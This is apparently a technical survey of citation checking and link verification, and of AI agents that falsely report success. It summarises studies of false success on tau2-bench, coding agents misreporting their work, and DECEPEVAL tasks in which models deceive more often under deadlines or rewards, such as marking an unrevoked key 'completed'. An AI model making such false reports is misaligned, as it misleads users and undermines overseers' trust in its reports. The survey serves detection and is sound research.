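When a model bases its answers on a source, correcting an error in the source corrects later answers. A model that answers from memory may avoid the source's error, but correcting the source won't fix errors in its memory. Citing pages the model didn't rely on also makes an answer look better supported than it is, because five pages picked to match an answer it already had are weaker evidence than five pages that led it to the answer.

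### Three ways to add citations

The order in which a system searches, writes and cites affects both support and coverage, the share of claims that have a citation.

| Design | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Write claims and citations together from retrieved passages | The model can attach the wrong passage | The model can leave claims uncited |
| Write first, then look for sources | The search can return a page that only shares words with the claim | Software can search for a source for every claim |
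| Choose quotations first, then write from them | Errors come mainly from paraphrasing or combining quotations | The answer can include only what the quotations support |

*Cited but Not Verified* mentions a 2025 study in which Saxena and colleagues compared citing during writing with citing afterwards. They found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness. Searching for sources afterwards probably gives better coverage, since software can try every sentence. Citing while writing is probably better for correctness, since the model can use the passages as it writes.

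Wallat and colleagues regard citations added after a sentence is written as unfaithful by design, because the source can't have influenced the sentence. Citing while writing allows faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. The prompt for Command R+ made the model write the answer first without citations and then with them, which may have encouraged it to match words.

Adding citations afterwards can also leave the riskiest claims uncited. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool worked this way and withheld citations to cases marked as overruled. In one answer, an uncited sentence repeated a rule from a Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled. The decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. A citation would have let the reader discover that the rule was no longer valid.

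Quoting first keeps the source's wording available while the model writes. Even when software copies the quotations, as in Yeung's system and Anthropic's Citations feature, the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Quoting first also suits narrow questions better than broad ones. A sentence about the barrage's delay needs a quotation for each date, while an overview of tidal power in Europe may need dozens of quotations that nobody has yet connected.

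In a related test on AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the research notes that the orchestrator received with extracts from the pages those notes cited. On 50 questions, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, while the score for overall report quality barely changed. Each figure has a standard error of two to four points, so the gain in precision is more convincing than the gain in recall. When they instead kept the notes and told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, precision rose to 91.0% and recall to 69.6%.

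## Checking references after the text is written

Handles, restricted decoding and citation features require control over the software that writes the answer. An editor, a judge or a reader has only the finished text, but can still check its references. An assistant's runtime can also check the references in a draft before the user sees it.

A checking program usually works in six steps:

1. It finds the references in the text.
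2. It splits each reference into fields, such as title, authors, year, journal and identifier.
3. It looks the reference up. For papers, it can search Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, PubMed, which covers biomedicine, or OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research in all fields. For web pages, it can request the address and search the Wayback Machine.
4. It compares the reference with the closest records, allowing for small differences.
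5. It decides whether the reference is real.
6. It repairs, deletes or flags the references that fail.

### Where the steps fail

A mistake in an early step can make a real reference look invented later. PDF files cause many of these mistakes because the software has to work out from the layout where one reference ends and the next begins. This is the main reason İlter's first audit greatly overcounted untraceable citations.

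Splitting a reference into fields is also unreliable, since every journal has its own order and abbreviations. The AtomGPT checker, a free web tool, uses a language model for this, so its verdict on the same reference can change between runs. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS papers that Ansari classified. The checker extracted authors from 78 of them and a journal or conference from only 44.

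The lookup can fail because no registry is complete. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, gave language models access to several databases. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from one database and present in another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, access to a lookup tool more than tripled the share of real references it wrongly flagged. Registries also limit how many requests a program can make. If Semantic Scholar, the index that AtomGPT searches, rejects a request, the reference gets a score of zero, as if no such paper existed.

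Approximate matching needs a rule for how much each field counts. AtomGPT scores the similarity of the title ($s_t$), authors ($s_a$) and journal ($s_j$) from 0 to 100 and combines them:

$$S = 0.60\,s_t + 0.25\,s_a + 0.15\,s_j.$$

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 "partial" and less than 60 "likely hallucinated". If the program can't extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title's score instead. A reference with a real title, invented authors and no journal therefore scores $60 + 0 + 15 = 75$, which is "partial". But if the program also fails to extract the authors, the same reference scores 100 and is labelled "verified".

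AtomGPT labelled six of the 100 fabricated references "verified", and two of those had no extracted authors. The weights also favour titles over authors, which is wrong for this task. Fabricated titles were on average 62% similar to a real one, but the authors were only 8% similar, so author mismatches were a much more reliable sign of fabrication.

Researchers disagree about what a checker should flag. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a reference as fake if any important field contradicts the record, but tolerates some differences between a preprint and its published version. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a reference only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong. Kim and colleagues found that the definition can change which checker performs best.

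### Checking links with urlhealth

Web addresses are easier to check because they need no splitting or approximate matching. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth that requests an address and returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Response from the server | Copy in the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Success | Not checked |
| Dead | "Not found" | Yes |
| Likely hallucinated | "Not found" | No |
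| Unknown | Any other error, or no connection | Not checked |

This is more cautious than the method they applied to the ten systems, which counted most other errors as failures too.

They then gave the program to three models as a tool and asked them 435 questions from ExpertQA, a dataset written by specialists in many fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search the web, check their links and replace bad ones while writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn, because Google's interface did not allow both tools at once.

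The share of links that did not resolve fell sharply for all three models, but the rates in the paper's text differ from those in its results table. The table below shows both sets of rates. Those from the results table combine "dead" and "likely hallucinated" links.

| Model | Before | After, according to the text | After, according to the results table | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
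| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The results table lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links and 0.5% of Gemini's as likely hallucinated. Both figures are higher than the total rates of non-resolving links in the text, which is impossible if they describe the same links, because every hallucinated link is also non-resolving. The table may include links that the models proposed and later removed, since its percentages are shares of all links "proposed". That would explain the figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but it fits Claude less well, because Claude's rate would then have risen between the proposals and the final answers.

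The paper's claim that Gemini's rate fell by a factor of 79 therefore depends on which count is right. Even by the worse figure for each model, the rates fell by a factor of six to nine, so the tool clearly helped.

Some of the unknown links are probably dead too. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from an earlier set of answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share is dead here, these links would raise the starting rates and add one or two percentage points to each model's final rate, which would put GPT-5.1 and Claude above 2% on either count.

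The results also depend on the model acting on the verdicts. In a preliminary test, the smaller gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its final links were still not live, and 48 were hallucinated. The runtime could prevent this by storing the verdicts and removing any link marked "likely hallucinated" from the final answer.

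A model can replace a dead link with a working link to an irrelevant page. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so such a replacement would count as an improvement.

### Why most alarms can be false

When a web page doesn't exist, the server usually reports that. A registry of scholarly works can only report that it found no match, and the work may still exist, so reference checkers raise more false alarms than link checkers. If most references are real, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that many of the flagged references are real.

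Suppose a text has 1,000 references, of which 3% are fabricated. A checker flags 95% of the fabricated references (its recall) and 5% of the real ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 28.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Real | 48.5 | 921.5 | 970 |

The checker raises 77 alarms, but only 28.5 of them, or 37%, are right. In general, if $p$ is the share of fabricated references, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

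$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $p$. If a model writes references from memory and 20% are fabricated, 83% of the same checker's alarms are right. In published conference papers, Russinovich and colleagues usually found a fabrication rate below 1%. At a rate of 0.5%, only 9% of the alarms are right. The same checker could therefore work well on a chatbot's first draft but badly on a conference's accepted papers.

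Raising the checker's recall hardly increases the share of its alarms that are correct. If 3% of references are fabricated, a checker that caught all of them but still flagged 5% of the real references would be right in only 38% of its alarms. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the original recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

### How accurate the checkers are

Neralla and colleagues tested AtomGPT on 100 references, all of them fabricated, so they can't say how many of its alarms would be false. It judged 66 "likely hallucinated" and 28 "partial", and they count both as detections, for a total of 94. As they point out, a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100.

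Other tests include real references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tried five tools (CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker, Hallucinator, HalRef and RefChecker) on 104 references from three documents. The researchers had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on 3,356 references, 467 of them fake, from real manuscripts. CiteAudit searches its own memory of earlier checks, then the web, then scholarly sources. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) used the same references to test CiteAnchor, which adapts its search to papers, books or web pages. The figures for Claude and GPT-5.1 in the table come from the HALLMARK benchmark, in which most of the fabricated references are artificial.

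The last column applies the formula to each checker, assuming that 3% of references are bad.

| Checker | Bad references flagged | Real references flagged | Correct alarms at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 6% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 6% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 6% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 3% |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 6% |
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 36% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81% | 2% | 57% |
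| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookups | 92% | 16% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 6% |

HalRef flagged real references about as often as bad ones, so its flags did not help identify the bad ones in this test. CiteAnchor misses more fakes than CiteAudit, but a higher share of its flags are correct because it flags far fewer real references.

The tests use different references and different definitions of a bad one, so small differences between their results mean little. The test of the five tools is small, and 26 of its 33 bad references come from one document. It may also be unfair to some of the tools, because HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mostly cover computing, linguistics and physics, and HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences.

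RefChecker's 51% false alarm rate is particularly hard to reconcile with the large audit by Russinovich and colleagues, who developed the tool. They usually counted fewer than 1% of references as hallucinated, so they can have wrongly counted at most about 1% of the real ones. Their narrow definition of a hallucination probably explains much of the difference, because it ignores wrong years and journals, which the smaller test treats as problems.

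Results on artificial errors can be misleading. In a test with references that Shi and colleagues had deliberately altered, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the fakes and flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references. In a test with references from real manuscripts, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889 genuine references, or 48%. References in real manuscripts are messier, with missing fields and several published versions. CiteAudit's accuracy also depends on the model it uses. When Tong and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it caught 77% of the fakes rather than 95%.

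Models that judge references from memory do especially badly on new papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main HALLMARK test, which come mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Some newer models kept their false alarm rates low, but Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out that these models had seen the papers in training. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

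Kim and colleagues got their best results by checking references in two stages. Their program, bibtex-updater, used fixed rules to compare each reference with databases, then passed only the uncertain ones to a language model with lookup tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this caught 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They call these results an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. At these rates, if 3% of references were fabricated, only about 45% of the flagged references would be fabricated.

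### Deleting references or asking a person

With the assumed checker (95% recall and 5% false alarms), deleting every flagged reference would remove 48.5 real references along with 28.5 fabricated ones, but it would cut the fabricated share of the remaining references from 3% to about 0.16%. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's list of further reading, where the user loses one good link in twenty and can search for more. In a scientific paper or a court filing, a deleted reference may be the only evidence for a claim, and deleting it leaves the claim in the text without support.

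Human review makes better use of the same alarms. If checking a reference takes three minutes, a person needs about four hours to check the 77 flagged references, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. The reviewer can keep the real references among those flagged, but the 1.5 fabrications the checker missed still get through.

A second automatic check could reduce the work further. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, 92% of the references that both checks flagged would be fabricated. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If one database lacks a paper from a small journal, others probably lack it too, and both checks may misread the same badly formatted reference.

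Conferences that reject papers over invented references leave the final decision to people. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, ran an automatic check on its 2026 submissions. The check had a significant rate of false alarms, such as flagging references to papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore reviewed every paper with flagged references before the conference rejected any, and authors could appeal. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, had human experts confirm its automatic flags in 2026 and rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted.

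Reviewers can work faster if a checking tool explains why it flagged each reference. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* shows a CiteAudit report that flags two of 34 references and explains each problem, such as an identifier that belongs to a different paper.

### Recovering the intended source

Some bad references can be repaired because they still identify a real work. Tong and colleagues examined 423 of the fake references from the CiteAudit test by hand and traced 252 to a single real source. In 73% of those, only the author names were wrong. The other 171 matched no source or could have referred to several.

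CiteAnchor first compares each field of a reference with the records it finds and decides whether the reference is correct as written. If the reference is wrong, the program then looks for a real work that the remaining details identify, and it proposes a correction only if exactly one work fits. One reference, for example, had the title of the real paper ATOM3D, but seven of the ten authors it listed were not on that paper. The reference was therefore wrong, but its title still identified the paper it should have cited.

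With GPT-5.6 Luna, CiteAnchor proposed a source for 66% of the traceable references, and 95% of its proposals were right. It correctly flagged 92% of the untraceable references and proposed no source for them. The same model with ordinary web search proposed a source for 85% of the traceable references but handled only 31% of the untraceable ones correctly. For the rest, it either accepted a fake reference or suggested a source that the evidence did not establish, which, if applied automatically, would replace an invented reference with a misattributed one.

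Web search can also mislead a checker because invented references spread, and a page that merely repeats a citation is weak evidence that the cited work exists. In another case, several web pages repeated a reference to a survey paper that does not exist. CiteAudit, running on the same model, accepted the reference after finding one of these pages. CiteAnchor looked up the reference's identifier, found that it belonged to a different paper, and rejected the reference.

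Even when CiteAnchor repairs a reference correctly, a person still has to check whether the recovered paper supports the claim, because CiteAnchor doesn't read the sentence that cites the paper.

### Checking afterwards or preventing the error

A system can prevent invented references, rather than repair them later, by not letting the model write references itself. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a form of handle substitution that does this for scholarly citations. Prevention and later checking differ in cost, delay and coverage.

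| | Software fills in the reference | A program checks it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per reference | About a third of a cent per reference for CiteAnchor; about four cents per paper for RefChecker |
| Delay | A lookup in the runtime's own store | About a second per reference for CiteAudit; several rounds of correction for some models with urlhealth |
| Coverage | Only answers that the runtime assembles, and only items it has stored | Any text, but only items that registries or archives can confirm |

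Checking a single paper costs little, but the delay matters in a conversation. In the urlhealth experiment, Claude typically needed four rounds to check its links. Checking also sends details of the references to outside services, which may be a problem for a confidential manuscript. Tong and colleagues point out that running the language model locally doesn't solve this, because the searches still go to outside services.

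When a developer controls the assistant, preventing bad references is better than checking for them later, because it avoids the false alarms. Later checking is still needed for text from elsewhere, and for links that the developer's own search tool returns after the page has gone. A runtime can combine the two by testing each link before it gives the model a handle for it. It then tests each source once and never shows the model a link it has found to be dead.

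A web page can disappear after its link has been checked. A 2024 Pew Research Center study, which Rao and colleagues cite, found that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible. The remedy is to save a copy of the page when citing it. Services such as Perma.cc, which legal scholars proposed in 2014 for citations in law, store the page and give the copy a lasting address. The runtime could save each cited page in the same way and include the addresses of both the original and the copy in the answer.

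urlhealth's "dead" verdict means that the link no longer works but the Wayback Machine has at least one copy of the page, so the runtime can link to a copy instead. It should choose one saved close to the date the assistant read the page. A copy from years earlier may lack the figure that the answer cites, and a later one may contain only the website's error message.

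## False claims that a task succeeded

A false success, or false claim that a task is complete, can occur even in an answer whose references are all genuine. A sentence such as "Your report is live" may contain no link, citation or other reference for a checker to look up.

"It is done" combines four claims. In the publishing example, any of them can be the first to fail:

1. The assistant called the action. This is false if it writes that it has published the report without ever calling `publish_page`.
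2. The tool reported success. This is false if the tool returns an error, for example because the text is too long, and the assistant says that the page is live anyway.
3. The state of the system changed. This is false if the tool returns `published` as soon as the website accepts the page, but the website then fails to store it.
4. The change meets the request. This is false if the page exists but lists only four of the six sources, or if the assistant published it on a test site that the user's colleagues can't open.

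The third claim can be true even if the second is false. If the connection drops just after the website stores the page, the tool reports a timeout although the page exists. An assistant that then reports a failure is honest but wrong, and retrying may publish the report twice.

An assistant that fails honestly admits that it did not complete the task, so the user knows to try again or ask someone else. A false claim of success is deceptive only if the assistant had information contradicting it. An assistant that believes a faulty tool's output can make a false claim without being deceptive.

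### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In each run, an AI agent acting for an airline, shop or phone company handles a request from a customer played by another model. Software then checks whether the final state is the one the task requires. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

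The agents failed in 1,730 runs, which Advani sorted by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" as an admission of failure. A message with both or neither counted as ambiguous. In a sample of 200 runs labelled as false success or honest failure, human labels matched 91.5% of the automatic ones.

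False successes made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. There were 616 in total, or about 6% of all runs. They occurred in roughly 10% of airline and retail runs and 0.4% of telecom runs.

GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

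Some of the 616 claims may have been true, because the benchmark has errors. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that follows the policy and reports its work truthfully can still be counted as a false success. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the original airline tasks that keeps only 26 of 50. Some of the excluded tasks had answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies and retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected wrong expected actions in all three domains.

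### The low rate in telecom

In the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated customer does part of the work, using a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on or off. If the agent falsely announces that mobile data works, the customer can check the phone and object. In the airline and retail tasks, by contrast, only the agent has access to the database.

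Advani suggests that this independent check may prevent false success, but treats the idea as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the benchmark, and it had just 15 false successes. It also differs from the other two domains in ways that could lower the rate without any checking:

- Many of the phrases that Advani searched for concern refunds, bookings and orders. "Your mobile data is working again" matches none of them, so a false success in those words would count as ambiguous.
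- The customer carries out many of the repairs, so the agent has fewer actions of its own to misreport.
- Software built the telecom tasks from small parts and confirmed that each solution works, so the answer keys are probably more reliable.
- The simulated customer made critical errors half as often in telecom (6%) as in retail (12%). An agent that carries out a mistaken request can fail the task while truthfully reporting what it did.

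The wording alone can't explain the gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure counted as a false success, the share would be about 21%, still less than half the airline rate. A better test would keep the tasks the same and vary only whether the customer can see the result.

### The higher rate in AppWorld

Advani's second dataset comes from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Some of these agents finish by writing `success` or `fail` to a database, so nobody has to interpret the wording of a message. Of the failed runs Advani analysed, 75.8% had the status `success`.

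This figure comes from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) and covers only some of their runs. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always write `success` when they finish, and excluded every run that stopped without a status. That left 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 of them marked `success`. The two remaining designs also had 1,042 runs that stopped without a status. If those count as failures, the share of false successes drops to about 49%, close to the rates for airline and retail.

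For a user, it matters more how often a claim of success is false. Let $f$ be the share of runs that fail and $c$ the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If every successful run ends with a claim of success, the share of those claims that are false is

$$\frac{fc}{fc + (1-f)}.$$

On tau2-bench, $f$ was 0.18 and $c$ was 0.36, so about 7% of the claims of success were false. For the two AppWorld designs, $f$ was 0.83 and $c$ was 0.49, so about 71% were false. The difference comes mostly from the failure rate, since the older models completed only about a sixth of their AppWorld runs. Even an agent that rarely misreports its failures can be unreliable when it claims success if its tasks are too hard.

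The problem also occurs in robotics. In the simulated robot tasks in *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed at least once sometimes mistook a failure for a success.

### Reports by coding agents

Coding agents are taking on longer tasks, and developers often read the final report without following each step. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work.

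Such episodes became less common over time, but the share that involved misreporting grew. Part of this growth may come from a shift towards command-line agents, which misreported their work more often than agents built into code editors. The increase was not statistically significant within either group.

These figures miss false reports that developers didn't notice. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore took a random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded coding sessions. They compared 435 reports with the agents' records up to that point and called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted or did not support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

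Unfaithful claims include wrong counts and mistaken explanations as well as false claims of success, and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true. The researchers did not count claims they couldn't settle, so the true rate may be higher. The developers in SWE-chat chose to share their sessions, and Tang and colleagues report that Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses for which the model is known. Other agents may have different rates.

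Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to study what kinds of false claims agents make. They took these from the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had found, keeping claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of claim | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Wrong account of a quantity, an action or a check | 45 | 13.3% |
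| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one group.

Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken. In one, the agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places, including a button on a chart. It had written supporting code for that button but never added the pop-up. The sample contains only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so it may underestimate how often agents invent actions.

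Most of the overstatements concern whether the result was complete or worked as promised. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main project, while the pull request tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was unchanged. The user noticed that it still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried another branch name, then found that it was using the wrong copy and pushed the changes to the right one.

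The tests, the merge and the push all took place. The first three of the four claims were true, at least for the main project, and only the fourth was false. A receipt for the push would not have exposed the error unless someone also compared the push's destination with the pull request.

In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version because the new one had not started. A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program.

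Most false reports in this sample also come with genuine artefacts but claim more than these show. A reader who asks for evidence will often receive some, and then has to check whether it supports the whole claim.

Correcting these reports after a challenge took users an average of 4.3 further turns, and the agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes on responses and tool calls. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average.

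### Detecting false reports automatically

A company that runs thousands of agents can't read every transcript, so it may ask another model to judge whether each task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 300 tau2-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

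No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the task's expected actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's last message.

Advani attributes the poor results to confident closing language. Given a false success and an honest failure, the judges rated the false success as more likely to be complete 70% to 82% of the time, although both runs had failed. This is partly expected, because an honest failure contains an admission. Closing language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The judges probably also had trouble determining the final state of the database from the transcript.

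Simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words reached about 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. If a person could review 10% of the runs, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the runs the classifier selected would be false alarms.

The classifiers had an advantage in the comparison because they had learned from labelled runs on the same benchmark, while the judges had seen no examples. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70. The classifiers learn which wording tends to accompany a false success in one setting and don't check the database.

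On AppWorld, a classifier that counted the agent's calls reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. This result is less useful than it looks because the test did not measure whether the classifier could tell a false success from a true one. All the runs had failed, and the task was to separate those marked `success` from those marked `fail`, which anyone can read from the status.

Yang and colleagues got much better results by comparing each claim with the records. Their program, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and look for the kinds of error in their taxonomy, such as a test result that belongs to a different version from the one the report describes. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, comparing it with the same model given the same records and a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

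| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Plain request | 59.7% | 78.8% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims. The scores aren't directly comparable with Advani's, because the task, the measure and the models differ. Still, they suggest that a recent model can be a useful judge when it checks one claim at a time against detailed records.

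In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, but the plain request did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, although the file had been absent before and the command normally creates it.

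FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful claims. If its errors are independent, a report with six faithful claims would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with FaithDetector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

### When a false report is deceptive

A false report doesn't by itself show that the agent was trying to mislead anyone. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, classify a report as deceptive only if it meets five conditions:

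- External evidence establishes the relevant facts.
- The agent received those facts before it reported.
- The report contradicts them on an important point.
- The contradiction could mislead the person who receives the report.
- An ordinary mistake, a technical failure or an openly disclosed failure does not explain it.

The push to the wrong branch probably doesn't qualify, because the agent seems to have discovered only later where the pull request pointed. The second condition requires only that the facts be in the agent's context, not that the agent know them. A model can overlook a tool result, so the judge still has to rule out a mistake.

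The benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks that involve using tools and reporting the results, writing code, or managing long workflows. Each pair has a neutral version of a task and a version that adds an inducement to deceive, such as a deadline, a reward, a reader who can't check the work or a conflicting goal. In some of the tool tasks, software makes a call fail with an explicit error message, so the agent can see the true result. Claude Fable 5 judged the transcripts and agreed with the combined human verdict in 97% of a sample of 100.

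The table shows the average deception rate for nine models, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

| Task group | Neutral | With inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 10% (2–24%) | 51% (27–81%) |
| Coding | 10% (2–22%) | 37% (11–68%) |
| Long workflows | 31% (2–58%) | 87% (48–100%) |

Every model deceived more often with an inducement, and the rate could become high even for a model that rarely deceived without one. In the long workflows, Grok 4.5 went from 3% to almost 100%. Adding more inducements did not always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues combined all four kinds in tool tasks, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 19% of cases, compared with 59% for an incentive alone, because it refused the task more often.

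Some of the inducements come close to asking for a false report. In one task, an agent had to revoke a login key that might have leaked. The tool reported that it had aborted the operation, and the agent could not get the evidence needed to confirm a revocation. In the neutral version, the agent recorded the case as `escalated`. When told to work quickly and mark the ticket as completed, it wrote `completed`. The result therefore partly measures obedience to a bad instruction. The same record also listed the verification as `not_completed`, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction, but software that checked only the completion field would have closed the ticket while the key might still have been active.

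## Tying claims of success to execution records

The runtime carries out every tool call, so it can check much of what an assistant says it did. For each call, it can save a receipt that records the tool, the inputs, the output and the time. It then compares the assistant's claims with the receipts instead of judging how convincing the answer sounds.

### Receipts in NabaOS

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a runtime called NabaOS that works this way. In the publishing example, its receipt would have these fields:

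| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `id` | A unique label for the receipt |
| `tool_name` | `publish_page` |
| `input_hash` | A hash of the title and text |
| `output_hash` | A hash of everything the tool returned |
| `result_count` | 1 |
| `facts` | Page number 48213, status `published` |
| `timestamp_ms`, `duration_ms` | When the call ran and how long it took |
| `signature` | A code computed from some of these fields and a secret key |

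A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, so the runtime can later tell whether a saved output is the one the tool returned. The signature is a keyed hash, known as an HMAC:

$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\texttt{id} \mid \texttt{tool\_name} \mid \texttt{input\_hash} \mid \texttt{output\_hash} \mid \texttt{timestamp\_ms}).$$

Nobody can compute $s$ without the key $K$, which the runtime never shows the model.

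The signed string, as printed, omits the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change "3 emails" to "5 emails" and the signature would still match. Only the output hash covers these values, and it does so indirectly. A runtime that had kept the full output could check it against the hash and extract the count again, but signing every field would be simpler.

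A request passes through six stages:

1. The user makes the request.
2. The runtime runs the tool and creates the receipt.
3. The runtime gives the model the request, the tool's output, the receipt's label and an instruction to classify its own claims.
4. The model writes the answer, followed by a list of its factual claims, each with a type and the receipt that supports it.
5. Software checks each claim in the way its type requires.
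6. The user sees the answer with trust labels, which range from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

The types come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the sources of knowledge.

| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct result | "The page number is 48213" | Find the receipt, verify its signature, compare counts and facts |
| Inference | "Your colleagues will see it today" | Confirm that the premises are among the facts |
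| Comparison | "It is longer than your last report" | Confirm that the comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "The ministry expects a delay" | Confirm that the runtime fetched the source |
| Absence | "No earlier report covers this" | Confirm that the search returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | "Readers will find it useful" | None, so the software flags it |

The check on an inference covers its premises but not the reasoning. Basu doesn't explain how the software would decide whether a comparison is valid.

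### How well NabaOS detects errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios, adding about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a small classifier based on text features, detected 68% with 10% false alarms.

| Error | Detected |
|---|---|
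| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
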